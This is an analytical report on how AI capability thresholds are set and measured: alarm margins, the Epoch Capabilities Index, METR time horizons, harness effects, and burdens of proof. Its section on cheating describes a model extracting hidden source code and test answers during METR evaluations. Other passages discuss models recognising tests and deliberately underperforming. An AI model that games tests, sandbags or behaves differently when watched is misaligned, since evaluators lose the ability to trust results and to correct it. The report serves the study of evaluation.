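An early warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In the worst case, a company's models pass the alarm level just after a test. The company finds out at the next test, and only then starts to prepare safeguards. Meanwhile its models keep improving. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the highest safe level for the alarm is:

Alarm level = dangerous level × 2^(−(test interval + preparation time) ÷ doubling time)

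Suppose tests come every 3 months and safeguards take 5 months to prepare, so the company may need 8 months in all. If capability doubles every 4 months, it doubles twice in that time, so the alarm must be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every 7 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.2, and the alarm can be set at about 45 percent of that level.

| Months between tests | Months to prepare safeguards | Alarm level if capability doubles every 7 months | Alarm level if capability doubles every 4 months |
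|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55% | 35% |
| 3 | 5 | 45% | 25% |
| 6 | 5 | 34% | 15% |
| 3 | 24 | 7% | 0.9% |

Faster progress can make an old margin too small. A company might set its alarm at 45 percent of the dangerous level when capability doubles every 7 months. If the doubling time then falls to 4 months, its models go from the alarm level to the dangerous level in about 4.6 months. If 3 of those months pass before the next test, the company has about 1.6 months left to prepare safeguards that take 5 months. If AI is speeding up AI research, the doubling time may keep falling after the alarm, which would leave the company even less time than the formula gives.

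The company can lower the alarm level, test more often or prepare safeguards faster. A month cut from the time between tests helps as much as a month cut from preparation. Under METR's template, a company runs new tests every six months, or sooner if a model uses at least four times as much effective compute as the last one tested. Effective compute reflects both the number of operations and improvements in training methods. The compute rule automatically brings tests forward when progress speeds up, but it doesn't shorten preparation.

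Safeguards can take so long to prepare that waiting for an alarm makes no sense. Clymer and colleagues write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If preparation takes two years and the capability doubles every four months, the alarm would have to sound at less than 1 percent of the dangerous level. A company in that position should start work on the safeguards now and use the threshold only to decide when they must be in place.

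The calculation also requires a scale on which doubling has a clear meaning, such as time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, the alarm in the main example would sound at 10 hours if the time horizon doubled every 4 months, and at about 18 hours if it doubled every 7 months. Analysts who have only a percentage score first need to work out how it changes as models improve, because a score of 60 percent cannot double.

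### How vague are real thresholds?

A company can calculate a safety margin only if it has defined the dangerous level, and few companies have done so in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the documents in which 12 companies set out their approach to catastrophic risk. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each document from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard) on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "may consider", and two other researchers reviewed the initial scores.

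Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 percent. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, the median was 17 percent and OpenAI scored highest at 28 percent.

Quantitative risk thresholds were especially rare. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on them, and most relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company justified in advance why its thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk within its limits.

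A few thresholds include specific numbers. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is reached when a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. In cybersecurity, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI company Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs for certain attacks. One of Meta's thresholds involves software flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find.

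Companies have removed some numbers from later versions of their frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI progress. The next version of its framework mentioned only "historical rates", so outsiders no longer have a figure to compare with an estimate such as METR's 1.9 for Anthropic.

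Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous if it doesn't specify what the model is being compared with. Jackson and colleagues object that many companies compare a new model with existing AI rather than with what people can do without AI. If every model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass such a test while the total danger keeps growing. Companies also often don't specify whether they mean a novice or an expert user, although the same model may help the two very differently.

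The SaferAI scores measure what companies have committed to on paper rather than how safely they operate. A company may do more internally than it publishes, or fail to keep its promises. A precise threshold can score well even if it is far too high. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the finding that numbers are rare, which anyone can check against the documents.

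Companies have some reasons for relying on judgement. Stelling and colleagues describe the argument that AI risk management is young, that nobody knows which practices will work for abilities that don't yet exist, and that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky notes that companies might have taken years to publish anything if they had first researched every threshold thoroughly.

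These are good reasons to expect revisions, but they don't justify leaving a threshold undefined. A company can publish a provisional number, explain why it chose that number, and record each change and the reason for it. This would leave room for judgement but make it much harder to redefine "meaningful" after seeing a model's results.

### Estimating the probability of harm

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing vague cyber thresholds with estimates from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones influence others. Each variable has a set of possible states and a probability for each. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the rest.

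Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. Analysts would break the danger into variables such as the quality of AI-written messages, the ability to tailor them to a victim, the degree of automation and the strength of defences. They would then estimate each variable from tests, incident records and expert opinion. In one experiment the paper cites, 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for traditional attacks.

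Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60 percent chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, the chance that attacks outpace defences is 50 percent, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10 percent. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 percent. If a new test raises the first figure to 90 percent, the overall probability rises to 46 percent. Analysts can also change each input in turn to see which ability or defence affects the overall probability most.

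The method makes assumptions visible and shows how close a model is to the threshold. But its output is only as reliable as its inputs, and data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce. Recorded phishing attacks, for example, rose 311 percent between the second quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025, but the totals don't show how much of the increase AI caused. AI can't explain all of it, because the period began before ChatGPT existed. Experts also disagree about the severity of threats that have not yet occurred, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. The network's probabilities and the links between its variables can also go out of date, so both need regular maintenance.

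Jackson and colleagues do not calculate an actual threshold for phishing, so companies would still have to try out their method. It could help a company explain why it chose a particular test score and show when new evidence should change it. But a developer still needs a cutoff to decide whether to release a model, and it can't tell from a probability of 34 percent alone whether the risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues regard that as a question for society, because many people who would bear the risk have no say in the company's decision.

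## Why measure many AI systems on one scale?

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models reach near-perfect scores. A forecaster who relied on one benchmark would then have to start again with another, and could not compare a 2026 model with a 2023 model that was tested on different benchmarks.

A common scale lets analysts plot all these models in one series, draw a trend, and check whether its slope has changed. They can also measure how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading models. They can use that lag to estimate how many actors will soon have an ability that only one company has today. The two scales that forecasters use most are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

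### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI explains it with chess ratings. Each model has a number for its capability, as a player has a rating, and each benchmark has a number for its difficulty, as a chess puzzle can have. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines the three in one formula:

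Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72 percent. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is about 0.37, which gives 59 percent.

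Analysts can also work backwards from a benchmark score to estimate a model's capability. Suppose one model was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72 percent, while another was tested only on WeirdML and scored 59 percent. Both results imply a capability of 150, even though the first model's raw score is higher.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities, using all the results. Benchmarks can be compared because some models have been tested on several of them. If the same models do much worse on one benchmark than on another, Epoch's estimate of difficulty is higher for the first. Epoch publishes an average estimate for each model with a 90 percent interval around it.

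*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time. This trend was not built into the method, which fits only benchmark scores and uses no release dates or training compute.

The units are arbitrary because Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 is meaningful only in relation to other models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

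### How METR measures time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

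METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

The constant k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model's predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80 percent. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. Those two horizons make k about 0.53, so the model would have a 66 percent chance of success on a 4-hour task. The 1-hour figure is the better guide for someone who needs reliable work.

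A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across 2-hour tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each task, so their times resemble those of a freelancer or new employee rather than someone who knows the project well.

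### What the two series show

The table combines scores from Epoch AI with METR's time horizons. The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, in which METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour |
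| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 161 (outside estimate) | At least 16 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | No figure |

The two scales mostly agree on direction but not on every model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are level on the ECI, but Opus 4.5's time horizon is about 50 percent longer. METR's tasks are mostly about software, while the ECI covers more subjects, so a model that is unusually good at programming can do better on METR's scale.

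Small differences on the ECI mean little. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in Epoch's series up to early August 2026, but its 90 percent interval, 159.3 to 165.8, easily includes GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7. By November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked highest. That month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer tests of public models and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

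Epoch finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. At five points per doubling, 14 points a year would double the time horizon every 4.3 months.

Direct estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) uses METR's original tasks, while METR's own figures below are based on the larger set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a figure for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

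| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute (80% horizon) | Published May 2026 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

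Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from 12 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, that would take until about January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, May 2027 at four months, and spring 2028 at the older rate of seven months. The 89-day figure deserves the least weight because it comes from the shortest period and a few new models could change it.

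### Has the trend bent?

Both scales show faster progress from 2024, and the online essay *METR Time Horizons* found that the pace roughly doubled on each. Epoch's scores suggest the change began before reasoning models appeared. The best score rose by only 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Models without reasoning training then gained 7.6 points in eight months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The date of the change is uncertain because the interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

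The same essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and became harder to scale. Epoch's series shows no slowdown up to the summer of 2026. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the best score rose by 12.5 points in ten months, or about 15 points a year.

A new change in pace would take months to confirm. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the leading model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is about the size of the error on a single model's score. After six months the gap would be 7 points, and scores from a few models together would make the change fairly clear.

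Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to judge earlier than that. Todd reported in spring 2026 that it seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index, yet outside estimates placed it on Epoch's existing trend. A reader pointed out that both comparisons used Anthropic's data. Much of the difference may come from which models Mythos was compared with. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the industry's best, so the company could simply have caught up. Todd also thought an unusually large training run was a likely explanation.

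The 50% and 80% horizons can also show different trends. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50%, but on it or slightly below it at 80%. In the formula, a wider gap between the two means a smaller k, so the model completes some very long tasks while failing some short ones. This could be a real feature of newer models or noise from having few long tasks, so an acceleration that appears only in the 50% horizon is weak evidence.

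Public scores also leave out models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public scores could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that this interpretation is much harder to defend when Anthropic's internal models are included.

### From one crossing to wide availability

Epoch's 2026 estimate is that open-weight models are about four months behind the leading models. The table below gives a rough check of this using Epoch's published scores. For each open model, it lists the first model to score at least as high.

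| Open model | Released | ECI | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

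The lag has varied a good deal, and each entry is uncertain. The interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the model about seven months behind at the low end and less than three months behind at the high end.

This makes it possible to predict a later crossing from an earlier one. If a leading model first reached a dangerous level of ability in November 2026, an open model would probably reach it around March 2027, with a range of February to June (three to seven months later). Once that open model was released, its developer could no longer withdraw it or control who uses it. A government that needs a year to prepare for wide availability would have to start well before the first crossing.

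The forecast assumes that companies keep publishing strong models and that the particular ability spreads as quickly as general capability. It may also understate how far open models trail, since Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of these models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. Planners who worry about misuse should still prepare for the short lag, because being ready a few months early does much less harm than being late.

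The same scores show how many developers reach a level after the first one does. OpenAI reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google followed in November. Four developers had a model at 150 or above by the end of February 2026, seven by the end of April, and ten by the end of July. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points below 150 in November 2025, so Anthropic is counted only from February 2026. Such a small difference can move a date by months, so no single date in the count should be treated as exact.

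Training compute spread in a similar way, though more slowly. In Rahman and colleagues' data, GPT-3 passed 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the first downloadable model at that scale, Meta's OPT-175B, came out about two years later, in May 2022.

### When the tests run out

A common scale stays useful longer than any single benchmark, but it still needs tests that the best models sometimes fail. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 140 to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) increases the expected score from 25 to 72 percent, while a rise from 165 to 175 increases it from about 98.4 to 99.8 percent. Both rises represent the same amount of progress, but a few badly written questions could hide the second. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 percent, so a very strong new model might have no ECI score until Epoch adds harder tests.

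METR has the same problem with long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. If one of those five is broken, the success rate on them can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. This is why METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

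With so few hard tasks left, statistical methods affect the estimates more than they should. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older ones. If horizons double every four months, a 20 percent cut equals about five weeks of progress. That hardly changes the long-term trend, but it could easily change whether a model counts as having crossed a particular threshold.

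Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Someone has to design a task that takes a skilled person a week or more, pay several people to attempt it, and check that the scoring works, and models improve in the meantime.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Both scales favour work that a computer can mark automatically. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas much real work depends on earlier conversations, other people's preferences and knowledge of the project. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

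In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The tasks come from one small organisation, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high ECI score as proof that a model can replace staff.

Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on work inside those companies than METR's chart implies. If the internal horizon were always a tenth of the benchmark horizon, both would still have the same doubling time. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, the benchmark trend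 will increasingly overstate what AI can do at work, though four months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will.

If a scale overstates real ability, models will cross a safety threshold too early, which is often acceptable. But a forecast of job losses or research output needs data from actual work. A single general score can also miss a narrow danger. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks should look at Epoch's separate cyber index.

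### When the scale itself changes

Analysts sometimes compare figures that share a name but come from different versions of a scale. METR's website still uses GPT-5 as an example of a model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the figure from the original tasks. On the newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes. The model didn't improve, but someone who compared the old figure with a new model's result on the newer tasks would mistake the change in tasks for progress.

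The same thing happened much faster to the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the score of Claude Fable 5.1 went from 66 to 57 to 53 in about a week as the company removed a saturated test and added harder ones. GPT-6 Astra went from 61 to 55 to 53, so Claude Fable 5.1's five-point lead became a tie even though neither model had changed.

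The ECI shifts less, though a new result for one model can slightly change another's score because Epoch fits all models together. A mistake with the reference points can distort scores more. Todd was told that Anthropic had set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. Epoch instead sets the original June version to 130 and gives the October version 134.3. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, that error would stretch the upper part of the scale and turn a true 160 into about 162.7, adding roughly two months of apparent progress.

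Anyone who sets a threshold on such a scale should therefore specify the version. When the scale changes, they should re-score a few older models on the new version and move the threshold by as much as those models' scores changed before deciding whether any model has crossed it.

### Who measures, and with what access

Epoch can cover many models because it relies mostly on published results. It also uses scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which reduces the bias if companies report only their best results. It usually cannot score models that developers keep secret.

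METR has to run a model itself to measure its time horizon. This takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't attempt to cover every release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API for 10 business days before release and used five tasks to look for signs of faster AI research. The agreement was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This is much better than no outside check, but 10 business days limits how much testers can do to draw out a model's best performance.

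Testers also have to protect their questions, because a developer that keeps a copy of a private test could later train on it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private questions. METR likewise requires companies that host open models for its tests to keep no data.

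Government institutes can get access to models before release, but not always to everything they need. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way around OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the outside testers of Fable 5.2 before its release included the institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design.

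Developers have the fullest access because they can test unfinished models, use as much compute as they like and include internal systems months before anyone else sees them. Anthropic's index probably also uses more benchmarks than Epoch's, but Todd could not get a clear account of how the two differ. A company could publish its list of benchmarks and its scores for models that are already public, which would let outsiders check its index without an early model release.

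## How can anyone tell that a threshold has been crossed?

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but testers only see how it performed on particular tasks under particular conditions. A company that announces a crossing is therefore judging from uncertain evidence. Testing errors can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model each task, carries out the actions the model chooses, and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same benchmark on the same day because testers ran it in two different harnesses.

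ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and solve it in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

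ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model computes before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

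If someone had set a threshold at 90 percent without naming a harness, people could disagree about whether Astra had crossed it. Which score to use depends on the threshold's purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which also suits forecasters. A safety threshold should use the higher score, because people who misuse a model can use its developer's features too.

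Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still a large improvement, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general.

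### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. If they don't try hard enough, they may conclude that a model lacks an ability when they have only failed to find it.

For example, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after the company changed two settings. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It had also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match those in its own products, and the model then wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large effect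 from the same kind of change.

A low score is better evidence about one attempt than about the limit of a model's ability. Testers can be more confident that they have found that limit if they have tried several harnesses, prompts and tools and the score has stopped rising. Even then, someone may find a better method after release, which is one reason to add a safety margin.

### When the model cheats

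Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work with code that revealed the hidden tests.

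METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

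Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding the exploit may itself be a worrying skill. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

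METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That is reasonable evidence about an ordinary new model, but a threshold should also catch sudden jumps, and the long-term trend is a poor guide to whether one has happened.

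### Too few tasks

Even with a good harness and honest attempts, a score depends on which tasks the testers happened to choose. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, or 47 percent. With another 45 problems of the same kind, chance could easily move the score by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. A threshold at 50 percent would be well within that range.

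Time horizon estimates can be just as uncertain. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is more than two doublings above the bottom. Running the model more times on the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty from variation between attempts, but only testing it on more tasks would show whether the original ones were unusually easy or hard for it.

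Tests can also give conflicting results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, notes that an unreleased system, Model 2, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and neglected its general skills. If so, the narrower test is the better guide to whether Model 2 speeds up research.

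### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would in normal use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating was fairly easy to see, because more serious misbehaviour would probably have been visible too. METR might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

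Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence. Anthropic argues in its August report that this only partly undermines its checks for misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model really were dangerous. Testers can compare test results with the model's behaviour in everyday use, but they mostly get that evidence after the company has started using the model.

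### Two burdens of proof

Because the evidence is uncertain, the verdict often depends on who has the burden of proof. A company can either wait to add safeguards until someone shows that the model has reached the threshold, or add them unless it can show that the model has not.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 neither showed that the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold nor ruled it out. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, while those who could also use the model without its safeguards scored 63 percent, give or take 13 points. The model therefore improved scores by a factor of 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8. But the margin of error on the second score gives a range of about 2.0 to 3.0, before allowing for error in the first. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards because it was "no longer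 comfortable ruling out" the need for them. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the factor was 1.70, and Anthropic felt able to rule out that need.

If companies must add safeguards only when a crossing is proven, they will miss some real crossings. Weak elicitation, a shortage of hard tasks and deliberate underperformance by the model all leave a crossing unproven, so a company can avoid safeguards by testing badly. Requiring safeguards unless a company can rule out a crossing gives it a reason to test well, but causes more false alarms. Once a company's models saturate the available tests, even harmless models end up under heavy safeguards, and the company may be tempted to accept weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold.

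### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. In its February report, the company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, because the model was not close to doing all the necessary work. But most of the tests behind that claim had stopped being useful. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but it scored 0.613. The designer of the tests had chosen the 0.6 cutoff by judgement.

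Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether, with improved tools around it, the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. No participant thought so, according to the report. Staff found that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving. It thought the pace had been fairly steady but had low confidence in that estimate.

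METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) accepts the report's conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer on the survey of 16 people was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1 percent and at 45 percent had to give the same answer. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify but did not question the others in the same way, which could have biased the result downwards. One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50 percent, but Anthropic counted that person with the rest.

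The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read that the survey was a main input on "ruling out" the higher risk level, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR added that its own experiments had made it doubt people's ability to judge how AI affects their work.

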